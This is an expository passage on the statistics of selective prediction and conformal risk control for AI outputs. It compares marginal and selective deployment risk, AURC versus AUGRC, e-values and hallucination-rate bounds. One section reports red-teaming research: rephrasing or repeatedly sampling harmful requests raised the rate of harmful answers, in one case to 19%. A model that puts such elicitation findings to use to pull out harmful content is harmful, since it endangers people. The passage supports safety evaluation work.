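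For AI systems, correlation can come from using the same model everywhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar underlying models and therefore share failure modes. Buying from several companies may not solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that language-model traders in simulated financial markets with misleading information failed together and produced errors five to seven times those of a noise-only baseline. The paper's theory predicts that adding more traders would not average out the shared errors, but its experiments did not test this.

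Insurers call the build-up of such losses accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes three sources: a single point of failure, an outside event that hits many separate deployments (such as a court ruling that expands liability), and harm that arises as AI systems interact. All three can make a very bad month more likely without changing the expected total.

The calibration set is another shared cause. The TDR averages over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws one and uses the resulting threshold until it recalibrates. With 999 independent cases, a right-or-wrong loss and α = 0.001, the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring wrong report in the set. There is some cutoff score below which each case has a 0.2% chance of producing a wrong report. If none of the 999 cases produces one below that cutoff, the true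 MDR of the threshold exceeds 0.002. The chance of that is 0.998⁹⁹⁹, or about 13.5%. A hospital with 10,000 scans a month would then deploy an average of more than 20 wrong reports a month until it recalibrated. With 99,999 cases and the same α, this long-run monthly average would have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 1 across calibration sets.

A hospital that needs a limit on the realised total can start from Markov's inequality, which needs no assumption about correlation:

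P(total ≥ k) ≤ TDR / k

With an expected total of 10, the chance of 100 or more errors in a month is at most 10%. To bring this chance below 5%, the hospital would have to cut its expected total to just under 5. Statisticians use the same reasoning to control the *k-familywise error rate*, the chance of at least k false rejections. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, also covers methods that control *false discovery exceedance*, the chance that the share of false discoveries goes above a chosen value. These tail limits are usually stricter than limits on averages and allow fewer discoveries.

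### Unequal and extreme harms

A right-or-wrong loss counts every error as 1, so a misspelled finding and a missed tumour count equally toward a budget of 10 errors if the loss labels both reports wrong. Suppose that nine of the ten errors expected each month cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $10 million. The expected cost is about $10 million a month. If all ten errors cost $1,000 each, it would be $10,000, but the TDR would still be 10.

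A graded loss can record the difference, but Bai and Jin require a loss between 0 and 1. One option is to cap the harm, so that everything above some level counts as 1, but this hides the extreme cases. The other is to divide each harm by the largest possible harm. If the largest is $10 million, an ordinary $1,000 error has a loss of 0.0001, and a budget of $10,000 a month becomes a TDR of 0.001. Spread over a million inputs, that budget requires an α of one in a billion, and the calibration set would need 999,999,999 cases.

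In general, n + 1 must be at least the number of inputs times the largest possible harm, divided by the budget. This makes a marginal guarantee impractical for rare catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an expected-total formula can still hold when disasters are dependent, but only if the expected total is finite. Applying the formula also requires evidence about how likely the disasters are and how they depend on one another.

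### Rare failures at large scale

A small test can miss a failure that will happen many times in use. If 999 test cases contain no failures of a given kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over a million inputs, that would be about 3,000 failures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have several. At a billion queries a day, the expected number would be 1,000.

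The same model can also refuse a request once and comply with it later, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

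Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. For each query, they estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers n queries once each, and the answers are independent given the queries, then

expected number of failures = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

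chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The first line is the TDR of a model that never abstains, calculated on those queries with a right-or-wrong loss. With a deployment rule, only the deployed queries would contribute to the TDR.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test may not include. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is around 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000, the negative logarithm has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. At the same rate, it would be about 4.2 at 10,000 queries and 3.5 at 100,000, which is a highest probability of roughly 1 in 3,000. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test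 set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Experiments tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were less accurate. When made from 1,000 test queries, they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical model. An error of that size is tolerable for a warning, but too large for keeping a deployment within a limit of 10 failures a month. The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, and the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution.

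Later work has reduced the computation needed to estimate the individual probabilities. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and use more of their computation on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

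Small changes in wording make the total especially hard to predict. When Angell and colleagues rephrased one harmful request in 25 ways, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst version. If one query in 10,000 had a 19% chance of producing a harmful output and every other query had a chance of one in a million, a million queries would produce about 20 harmful outputs, 19 of them from just 100 queries. A test set of 1,000 queries would have a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, and in that case extrapolating from its average would give one harmful output instead of 20.

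## Which risk do people mean when they trust an output?

A doctor who trusts a deployed report is relying on the risk given deployment being low, and a limit on the SDR is the closest guarantee of that. People who run a whole system, or compare it with another, often need the MDR because they have to consider every input that might arrive. A hospital deciding how much to deploy also needs to know the loss from withholding an output, which neither risk includes.

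### What the reader of a report knows

Nobody knows when a scan arrives whether the hospital will deploy the model's report, but a doctor who later opens the report knows that it was deployed. In the earlier batch of ten scans, a doctor holding one of the four deployed reports faces a risk of 1 in 4. The marginal risk of 1 in 10 is lower only because it also counts the six reports the hospital withheld, and withholding them did not make the other four more accurate.

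Gui and colleagues build their method on this reading. They want the outputs they certify to be "mostly correct". In their radiology example, at least 99% of the selected reports would agree with an expert's report. They prefer this guarantee because doctors can use a certified report as it stands. They contrast it with the guarantees of two other methods for language models. One generates several outputs until at least one is likely to be acceptable, but the user must work out which one. The other edits an output until its claims are likely to be true, which can make it vague. Gui and colleagues also put limiting errors ahead of deploying more reports, because a bad report can do grave harm in medicine.

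Bai and Jin recommend MDR for a fixed risk budget, but warn that a rule can stay within the budget by deploying a few risky cases. They recommend SDR when the user wants to deploy only low-risk cases. In their example of ranked diagnoses, an MDR limit could let doctors run every confirmatory test on the few patients for whom they used the model, which would save those patients nothing. Bai and Jin therefore call SDR "more sensible for AI integration", since people should trust AI only where it improves on the usual human work.

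The paper's applications limit selective deployment risk (SDR) when choosing drug candidates, and marginal deployment risk (MDR) when predicting patients' health outcomes in daily batches of 50, where the concern is the total error across a batch. Drug discovery could use either one. A company with a fixed laboratory budget would want to limit the total wasted on false leads, while a chemist about to spend a month on one compound would care about the average waste per selected compound.

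If most batches have no deployments, selective deployment risk can be far below the reader's risk, so the reader needs a bound on the risk given that an output is deployed.

### A limit written into a contract

Khosravi and Huo imagine a hospital with a chatbot and a contract under which at most 5% of *released* answers may fail the automatic check. Suppose staff ask 10,000 questions and the hospital releases 2,000 answers. The contract allows 100 failures. A limit of 5% of all questions would allow 500, or a quarter of the answers that staff received.

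The contract also applies to this hospital's own answers at every moment. The hospital can't average its failures with those of other hospitals or wait for the end of the quarter, and a cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would already breach the contract. An SDR guarantee would not be enough, because SDR is an average over many hypothetical batches. Khosravi and Huo bound the failure rate on the actual stream, and rejected the closest earlier method because it also counts failures among unreleased answers.

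A cap on the failure rate among released answers also has a weakness, because releasing more easy answers raises the number of failures it allows on hard ones. If the hospital also released 1,000 correct answers about visiting hours, the contract would allow 50 more failures on medical questions. A careful contract would set a separate cap for each type of question.

### The view before the selection

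Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for telling a patient how likely a prediction is to be wrong once a system with a fixed threshold has accepted it. To judge a system as a whole, they want the MDR, because at that stage nobody knows which predictions the system will accept.

The same patient can face both risks at different times. Before the scan, a patient in the ten-scan batch has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a wrong AI-written report. If the hospital deploys the report, the chance rises to 1 in 4. If it withholds the report, the chance falls to zero and the patient depends on the radiologist instead.

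A hospital deciding whether to buy the system is in the same position as the patient before the scan, because it doesn't know which reports it will deploy or which patients will come. The MDR is therefore the right measure of errors from the model, but the patient's full risk also includes the radiologist's errors on the withheld scans.

### Comparing systems across thresholds

If two systems have the same deployment rate, the choice of risk doesn't affect their ranking, because the MDR is the risk given deployment multiplied by that rate. The rankings can differ when the deployment rates differ, or when researchers average over many thresholds to get one score for a system.

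The usual average is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). Researchers sort the test outputs from most to least trusted, calculate the share of errors among the top one, the top two and so on up to the full set, and average these shares. Traub and colleagues propose the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), which uses the same groups but divides the number of errors in each group by the total number of test outputs. Lower values are better for both measures.

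The two risks can rank systems differently even on ten outputs. Suppose system A makes one error, on its most trusted output, and system B makes two, on its fourth and fifth most trusted.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ten outputs | 1 | 2 |
| Share wrong among the top output | 100% | 0% |
| Share wrong among the top five | 20% | 40% |
| AURC | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| AUGRC | 0.095 | 0.12 |

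B has the better AURC, and A has the better AUGRC. A hospital that deploys only the top three outputs should choose B, and one that deploys five or more should choose A.

The difference comes from the weight of a confident error. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, proved that in a large population AURC is a weighted average of the loss over all inputs. If G is the share of inputs that the system trusts no more than this one, the weight is

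−ln(1 − G)

An error has a weight of 0.69 at the median, 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and 6.9 at the 99.9th, and the weight has no upper limit. In AUGRC, the weight is G, because a system accepts an output at the 99th percentile under 99% of possible deployment rates. The most trusted error in AUGRC therefore counts at most twice as much as one at the median.

For right-or-wrong losses, Traub and colleagues derive a formula for AUGRC in terms of accuracy and AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

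AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)²

AUGRC is the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, either both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. With an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.8, AUGRC is 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023. If the hospital picked a deployment rate at random, about 2.3% of all inputs would produce an error that the system lets through. With random confidence scores, it would be 5%.

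Traub and colleagues set five requirements for such a measure. It should depend on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the confidence ranking, and it should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same. It should also measure the ranking in an interpretable way, work with any confidence score, and work with any loss. By their analysis, AUGRC meets all five, while AURC fails the requirements on improvement and interpretable ranking.

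In a comparison of 13 confidence-scoring methods, switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six data sets. The ranking under each measure was stable across 500 resamplings of each test set, which suggests that the change was not an accident of the test data.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one method had better accuracy and a better confidence ranking than its rival but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in all, caused this reversal. The researchers looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore penalise a method for mistakes in the labels.

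### Replies to the case against AURC

AURC still has a meaning despite the objection. Franc and colleagues had already interpreted it as the expected selective risk if someone picks the target deployment rate uniformly at random. The weakness is the uniform choice, which gives rates between 0 and 1% as much weight as rates between 80% and 81%, although few hospitals would install a system to use it on fewer than 1 in 100 scans. At such low rates, the selective risk also depends on a handful of test cases.

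Zhou and colleagues summarise the objection but keep AURC, and study how to estimate it and train models to reduce it. Their formula narrows the dispute to how heavily to count a confident error, since AURC and AUGRC are both averages over all inputs. A heavy weight makes sense for a hospital that will deploy only the few percent of outputs it trusts most. It would do better still to measure the risk at its own deployment rate, and Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range in such cases.

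Later work has found limits to AUGRC as well. *One Score, Two Decisions*, an August 2026 study of rare diseases, compares two confidence scores for the same predictions. The paper points out that both scores then have the same accuracy, so AUGRC's formula makes it rank them exactly as AUROC does, and it cannot serve as an independent check. In one test, the average over all thresholds favoured one score, but the other was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point. The paper treats that gap as unresolved. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) adopts AUGRC, which it describes as an average of "accepted-error mass", and warns that the method of numerical integration can change a comparison.

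### Chow's price for abstaining

A measure of errors alone doesn't count the loss from withholding outputs. Chow's expected cost includes it by adding a fixed penalty ε for each abstention to the MDR. This total can't be computed from the selective risk alone, because a 5% risk could come from deploying ten reports or ten thousand.

Since the total is a sum, the hospital can minimise it one input at a time by comparing each output's expected loss with ε. Under an MDR or SDR limit, however, a good output can make it possible to deploy a bad one.

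Suppose that 900 of a model's 1,000 outputs each have a 1% chance of error and the other 100 each have a 30% chance. Deploying everything gives 9 + 30 = 39 expected errors, or 3.9%, so an MDR rule and an SDR rule with 5% targets would both deploy all 1,000. If a radiologist's review counts as a tenth as bad as a wrong report, Chow's rule withholds the 100 risky outputs, because reviewing them is as bad as 10 errors and avoids 30 expected errors.

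Franc and colleagues show that the cost rule and the selective-risk rule both use a cutoff on each input's expected loss. A hospital can therefore also use its risk target to find how many wrong reports it treats as equivalent to one review. In the earlier example, where a model's error chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 5% SDR rule deploys outputs with an error chance of up to 10%, so a hospital using it is acting as if one review is as bad as 0.1 wrong reports. The 5% MDR rule has a cutoff of 31.6%, which implies that one review is as bad as about 0.32 wrong reports.

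Per 1,000 inputs, the MDR rule produces 50 expected errors and withholds 684 outputs, while the SDR rule produces 5 and withholds 900. The rules can be compared by counting each withheld output as ε wrong reports and adding the expected errors. With ε = 0.1, the totals are 118 for MDR and 95 for SDR, so the SDR rule has the lower total. With ε = 0.3, they are 255 and 275, so the MDR rule does. Neither value of ε is correct in itself. The totals are equal when ε is about 0.21.

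A fixed MDR target also implies a different value for a radiologist's time whenever the model changes. If a better model had error chances spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the cutoff of the 5% MDR rule would fall from 31.6% to 14.1%. The hospital would then value a radiologist's time at less than half as much as before, although neither the radiologist's pay nor the harm of a wrong report had changed. The cutoff of the SDR rule would stay at 10%, but only because both examples spread the error chances evenly from zero. With a different spread, it can change too. In the example with 100 risky outputs, the SDR rule deployed outputs with an error chance of 30%.

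### When some errors cost more than others

Chow's simplest rule gives all errors the same penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for language models that may refuse to answer. Half of its 15,000 questions have answers, and the other half call for a refusal, for instance because they contain a false premise or lack necessary information. A correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer to question i loses Lᵢ points, and refusing an answerable question loses a fixed C points, with C set to 2.

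To set the costs, language models looked at four questions at a time and chose the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. The researchers combined these choices into a scale with a median of 2 and a range from 0.07 to about 105. They also asked 25 students to judge 1,500 of the questions, and the students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The students' judgments therefore give some support to the order of the costs, but the absolute numbers depend on the researchers' decision to set the median at 2.

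For an answerable question, let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L and refusing has a value of −C, so the model should answer if

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C = 2, the right confidence threshold depends on the question's cost. A question with a cost of 2 is always worth answering, but a cost of 5 requires 50% confidence, a cost of 20 requires 86%, and a cost of 100 requires 97%.

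Lei and colleagues also prove that two systems can have the same selective risk at every deployment rate and still differ in utility. Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, including two errors with losses of 1 and 50. The first system ranks the less serious error third by confidence and the more serious one eighth, and the second system swaps them. Both systems have the same share of errors at every deployment rate, but if each deploys its top five answers, the first incurs a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 50.

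This result is an argument against right-or-wrong losses, since the two systems would differ under a graded loss. It does not favour marginal accounting, because the systems also have the same MDR at every threshold. Lei and colleagues also object that even graded losses ignore the benefit of a right answer. They compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and would do 0.1 units of harm if wrong with one that has a 90% chance of being right and would do 1 unit of harm if wrong. The expected harm is 0.09 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so a rule that ranks by expected harm would deploy the nearly worthless answer first. If a right answer is worth 1 unit, the expected values are 0.01 and 0.80.

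A related criticism of AUGRC is that it cannot distinguish a proper refusal from an unnecessary one, because it assigns no risk to rejected inputs. The same is true of MDR and SDR.

### What benchmarks and medical studies report

Published accuracy figures for language models often mix the two denominators. UtilityBench reports accuracy as the share of all answerable questions that a model answers correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as an error does. The benchmark also gives each model's answer rate, so readers can calculate the errors per question asked and per answer given. Answers to questions that call for a refusal count as errors here. The last column is the benchmark's own score, UtilityAUC, which averages utility over all thresholds. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

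| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions asked | Wrong answers per 100 answers given | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42.7% | 11.9 | 27.7 | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.1% | 18.0 | 34.0 | 0.779 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.5% | 17.2 | 38.6 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.4% | 30.0 | 44.4 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.9% | 24.3 | 44.2 | 0.699 |

DeepSeek V3.2 gave fewer wrong answers per question than Claude Sonnet 5, but a larger share of its answers were wrong. The two GPT-5.6 models have almost the same selective risk but different utility scores. Sol made more errors per question than Luna, but it answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with Luna's 61%. The error rates are high partly because half of the questions should be refused, so they don't indicate how often the models err in ordinary use.

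The two measures can move in opposite directions for the same model. With reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 64% of the questions instead of 49%. Its wrong answers rose from 20.3 to 25.7 per 100 questions but fell from 41.3 to 40.4 per 100 answers. A company could truthfully advertise the change as an improvement by counting errors per answer, while a critic could call it a setback by counting them per question.

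Most research on selective prediction still divides by the number of accepted outputs. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls AURC a popular summary of performance, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, defines its measure the same way. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a November study of image classification, reports both AURC and the selective risk at deployment rates of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The figures at fixed rates are more useful because readers can convert them to MDR. For example, a selective risk of 5% at a deployment rate of 80% means an MDR of 4%. AURC alone is not enough to calculate either risk at a particular threshold.

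The selective denominator also appears in medical imaging. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) keeps the classifier's most confident predictions, defers the rest, and reports the error rate among those it keeps. That rate suits a doctor reading a retained result.

In screening, however, both denominators can make the errors that matter most look rare. Suppose a program reads mammograms from 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, and clears 600 women without a radiologist's review. If two of the 600 have cancer, the selective risk is 0.33% and the MDR is 0.2%, but the program has missed 40% of the cancers. Since only 0.5% of the women have cancer, a 1% limit on either risk would let the program clear all 1,000 and miss every case.

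## How can the marginal risk be guaranteed?

A hospital can keep its MDR at or below α by running one check on each new output. It adds up the losses of the calibration cases that scored no higher than the new output, adds 1 for the new output's unknown loss, and divides by the total number of cases. It deploys the output if

(1 + sum of calibration losses at scores ≤ the new score) / (n + 1) ≤ α

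where n is the number of calibration cases. Bai and Jin proved that this works for any model, any score and any loss between 0 and 1, as long as the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable. The proof doesn't need a large sample.

### An example with 99 calibration cases

With n = 99 and α = 5%, the denominator is 100, so the numerator can be at most 5. One unit covers the unknown loss, so the calibration losses can total at most 4.

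Suppose the loss is right-or-wrong, and the five lowest scores among the wrong calibration reports are 0.08, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.31. A new report that scores 0.25 has four wrong reports below it. The check gives (1 + 4)/100 = 5%, so the hospital deploys it. A new report that scores 0.31 gives (1 + 5)/100 = 6%, so the hospital withholds it. The hospital therefore deploys every report that scores below 0.31. With a graded loss, eight reports with a loss of 0.5 each would add up to the same total loss as four wrong reports.

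For right-or-wrong losses, a counting argument shows that the rule works. The hospital deploys a wrong report only if the new report is among the five lowest-scoring wrong reports in the set of 100 made up of the new report and the 99 calibration reports. Since the new report is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance of this is 5%, or less if the set has fewer than five wrong reports. If it has at least five and no scores are tied, the MDR is exactly 5%.

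Correct calibration reports add nothing to the sum. Four wrong reports below the new score count the same whether they are the only ones there or 80 correct ones are there too, and the denominator is 100 in both cases. The rule therefore doesn't distinguish a good group of deployed reports from a bad one, and it bounds only the marginal risk.

The minimum calibration size described earlier comes from the 1 in the numerator, which accounts for the unknown loss. At α = 5%, the minimum is 19 cases. With 18, the fraction is at least 1/19, or about 5.3%, so the hospital can't deploy anything. In general, the calibration losses can total at most α(n + 1) − 1. At α = 5%, this limit is 1 for 39 cases, 4 for 99 and 49 for 999, so the 1 in the numerator matters less as the set grows.

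### Risk-adjusted e-values

The counting argument doesn't carry over directly to graded losses, so Bai and Jin use *e-values*, a tool from hypothesis testing. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The more familiar p-value limits the probability of an event, which suits a loss of 0 or 1. In that case, the left side of the hospital's check is a kind of p-value. A graded loss needs a limit on an expected value, which an e-value provides.

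A *risk-adjusted e-value* is a number e, computed for one input, with two properties:

e ≥ 0 and E[L · e] ≤ 1

The e-value can have a large average, because only its product with the loss has to stay small on average. It can therefore be very large for harmless outputs, but only rarely for harmful ones.

The hospital deploys an output if e ≥ 1/α, which means an e-value of at least 20 for α = 5%. The proof that this keeps the MDR at or below α takes two lines:

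1. If the hospital deploys, then ψ = 1 ≤ α · e; if it abstains, then ψ = 0 ≤ α · e. Either way, L · ψ ≤ α · L · e.
2. Taking expected values, MDR = E[L · ψ] ≤ α · E[L · e] ≤ α.

Nothing in these lines depends on how the hospital computed e.

### Where the e-value comes from

The hospital still has to find such a number without knowing L. If the new loss were known, the hospital could pool the new case with the n calibration cases and choose a threshold from all n + 1 cases by a method that ignores their order. Each case's *deployed loss* is its loss if it scores at or below the threshold and zero otherwise.

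Each case then has some share of the total deployed loss. The shares add up to 1, and exchangeability means that the new case's expected share is the same as anyone else's, 1/(n + 1). Multiplying its share by n + 1 gives a quantity with an expected value of 1. That quantity is L · e if

e = (n + 1) / total deployed loss

for a new case at or below the threshold, and e = 0 for one above it. If the total is zero, the new case's deployed loss is zero too, so the bound still holds.

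For example, suppose three calibration cases and one new case all fall below the threshold, with losses of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in some order. The losses total 2, so e = 4/2 = 2. Depending on which of the four is the new case, L · e is 2, 1, 1 or 0, and these values average 1.

Bai and Jin set the threshold at the highest score where the total deployed loss, divided by n + 1, is at most α. Any case below this threshold has an e-value of at least 1/α, so the hospital deploys it. They chose this limit because the inequality in the first line of the proof holds with equality when e is 0 or 1/α. With a stricter limit, the hospital would deploy fewer outputs. A looser limit would usually push the total above α(n + 1) and the e-value below 1/α. They proved that the deployment rate would then fall to zero as the calibration set grows.

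In reality the hospital doesn't know the new loss, and both the threshold and the total depend on it. It therefore computes the e-value for every possible loss from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest. Since the true loss is one of these possibilities, the smallest e-value is never larger than the e-value at the true loss, and E[L · e] is still at most 1. The hospital could use a predicted loss instead, but the guarantee would then depend on the prediction.

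A higher assumed loss can only raise the total and lower the threshold, so an output that passes with an assumed loss of 1 also passes with any smaller one. We therefore don't need to search through all these values and can run the check from the start of the section with 1 in place of the unknown loss.

### Conformal risk control gives the same rule

*Conformal risk control* is an older and more general method, dating from 2022. It applies to any system with a single setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases. Each case i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) between 0 and 1 that never rises with λ. The method picks the smallest λ for which

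(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and guarantees that the expected loss of a new case at this setting is at most α.

Bai and Jin show that conformal risk control makes the same decisions as the hospital's rule when a higher λ means a lower score threshold and the loss is L · ψ, which is zero for an abstention. Lowering the threshold can turn a deployed error into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss never rises as λ increases. If a new output passes the hospital's check, a threshold at its score satisfies the condition above, so conformal risk control picks a threshold at least that high. Conversely, if an output scores below the chosen threshold, the calibration loss below its score is no greater than the calibration loss below the threshold, so the output passes the check.

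*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives another explanation of why the rule works. Someone who knew all n + 1 losses could pick the most permissive threshold that keeps the average deployed loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected deployed loss at that threshold is at most α. The hospital counts the unknown loss as 1, so its own threshold is never more permissive than that one, and its expected loss is no higher. The argument works without e-values, whose advantage is that they give each input its own number. Bai and Jin also use these numbers to control the SDR of a batch.

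The general method has the same minimum sample size, except at the boundary. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires α to be strictly greater than 1/(n + 1), which would rule out 19 cases at α = 5%, because it allows for losses that approach zero without reaching it. An abstention has a loss of exactly zero, so α = 1/(n + 1) is enough for the hospital.

### Is conformal risk control marginal or selective?

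Published papers disagree on whether conformal risk control is selective. Khosravi and Huo label it selective in a table of earlier methods, while *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* labels it non-selective and gives its target as E[L], the expected loss. Neither label is right in general, because the method bounds the expected value of whatever loss the user supplies.

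If the loss doesn't account for abstaining, the bound doesn't either. For example, *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) aims to make a model's predictions follow a known pattern, such as cancer survival falling as the stage rises. It widens each prediction into an interval, and the loss is 1 when a test finds that the intervals cannot fit the pattern. The model gives an interval for every input, so there is no deployment decision for the bound to cover.

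If the loss is L · ψ, the method bounds the MDR.

To bound the risk given deployment, the user can supply a loss that charges α for each abstention:

L · ψ + α · (1 − ψ)

The loss L · ψ + α · (1 − ψ) equals L for a deployed report and α for a withheld one. Its expected value is at most α exactly when E[L · ψ] ≤ α · E[ψ], which is the selective limit. If L is 0 for a right report and 1 for a wrong one, this expected value is Chow's expected loss with α as the penalty for abstaining.

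The standard guarantee doesn't cover this loss, because the loss can rise or fall as the threshold increases. When a hospital raises its score threshold and deploys one more report, the loss for that report falls from α to 0 if the report is right and rises from α to 1 if it is wrong. Angelopoulos adds a correction β, based on how much the average loss can change when one case is left out of the data used to set the threshold. If leaving out a case barely moves the threshold, β is small.

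In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 calibration images and targeted 90% accuracy among accepted predictions. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and just over 90% with it. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that the estimate is reliable.

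There is also a problem with how the paper states the selective guarantee. It subtracts β directly from the guaranteed accuracy, but β is an amount of loss per input received. The algebra gives

risk given deployment ≤ α + β / deployment rate

With β = 0.006 and a deployment rate of 10%, the excess could be 6 percentage points instead of 0.6.

This helps explain the two conflicting labels. Khosravi and Huo call a statistic selective if only released outputs contribute errors to it. The loss L · ψ fits that description, but bounding its average doesn't bound the failure rate among released outputs, the rate their hospital's contract limits. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate* is right that the standard method doesn't divide by the share of accepted inputs. But with the loss L · ψ, errors in withheld outputs don't count, although the paper's formula E[L] suggests they do.

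Other papers use the name "conformal risk control" for a different kind of guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses it for a threshold whose risk given deployment is at most α with high probability over the calibration data. The paper's separate "effective risk" counts abstentions as zero and so corresponds to the MDR. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also describes conformal risk control as a high-probability bound on selective risk, but calls that bound "marginal" because it may fail within particular groups of inputs.

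### The "hallucination rate" of a language model

A bounded quantity can have a misleading name even when the mathematics is clear. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal risk control to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". In the experiments, Google's Gemini Pro gives a main answer to each question and then ten more answers with some randomness. The researchers ask the model how many of the ten agree with the main answer, and use this count to measure confidence. The system gives the main answer if the count reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise.

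The loss, L · ψ, is 1 if the system answers and the answer is wrong, and 0 if the answer is right or the system abstains. The researchers choose the threshold with the standard formula, which bounds the MDR, the probability that the system both answers a new question and gets it wrong.

They call this quantity the hallucination rate or hallucination risk, and describe it as the expected proportion of hallucinations "in the responses". That is accurate if "I don't know" counts as a response. But a reader who sees "hallucination rate below 5%" will probably conclude that at least 95% of the model's answers are right. If the system answers 250 of 1,000 questions, the bound allows 50 wrong answers, which is 20% of the answers given.

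This gap also occurs outside the worst case, because Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose the threshold that abstains as little as possible, which uses up most of the error allowance. If risk changes smoothly with the threshold, the expected MDR is at least α − 2/(n + 1). With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, the expected MDR is between 4.8% and 5%. A system that answers 60% of questions would then be wrong in about 8% of its answers. The lower limit may not hold for a simple count of matches, which allows only a few different thresholds. The researchers also tried fractional counts based on the model's probabilities.

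They had a technical reason for not bounding the share of wrong answers. Dividing by the share of questions answered makes the loss non-monotone, so the guarantee they rely on would not apply. They criticise an earlier method for searching over thresholds as if such a loss were monotone.

In the experiments, software decided whether an answer counted as a "hallucination" by checking whether it matched the reference answer. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the software looked for words from the reference answer in the model's answer. The researchers checked 100 cases by hand and found no mistakes. For Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test with some long answers, that method made 13 mistakes in 100 cases, so the researchers had the language model rate the similarity of the answer to the reference answer from 1 to 10. With a cut-off of 7, this method made 4 mistakes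 in 100 cases.

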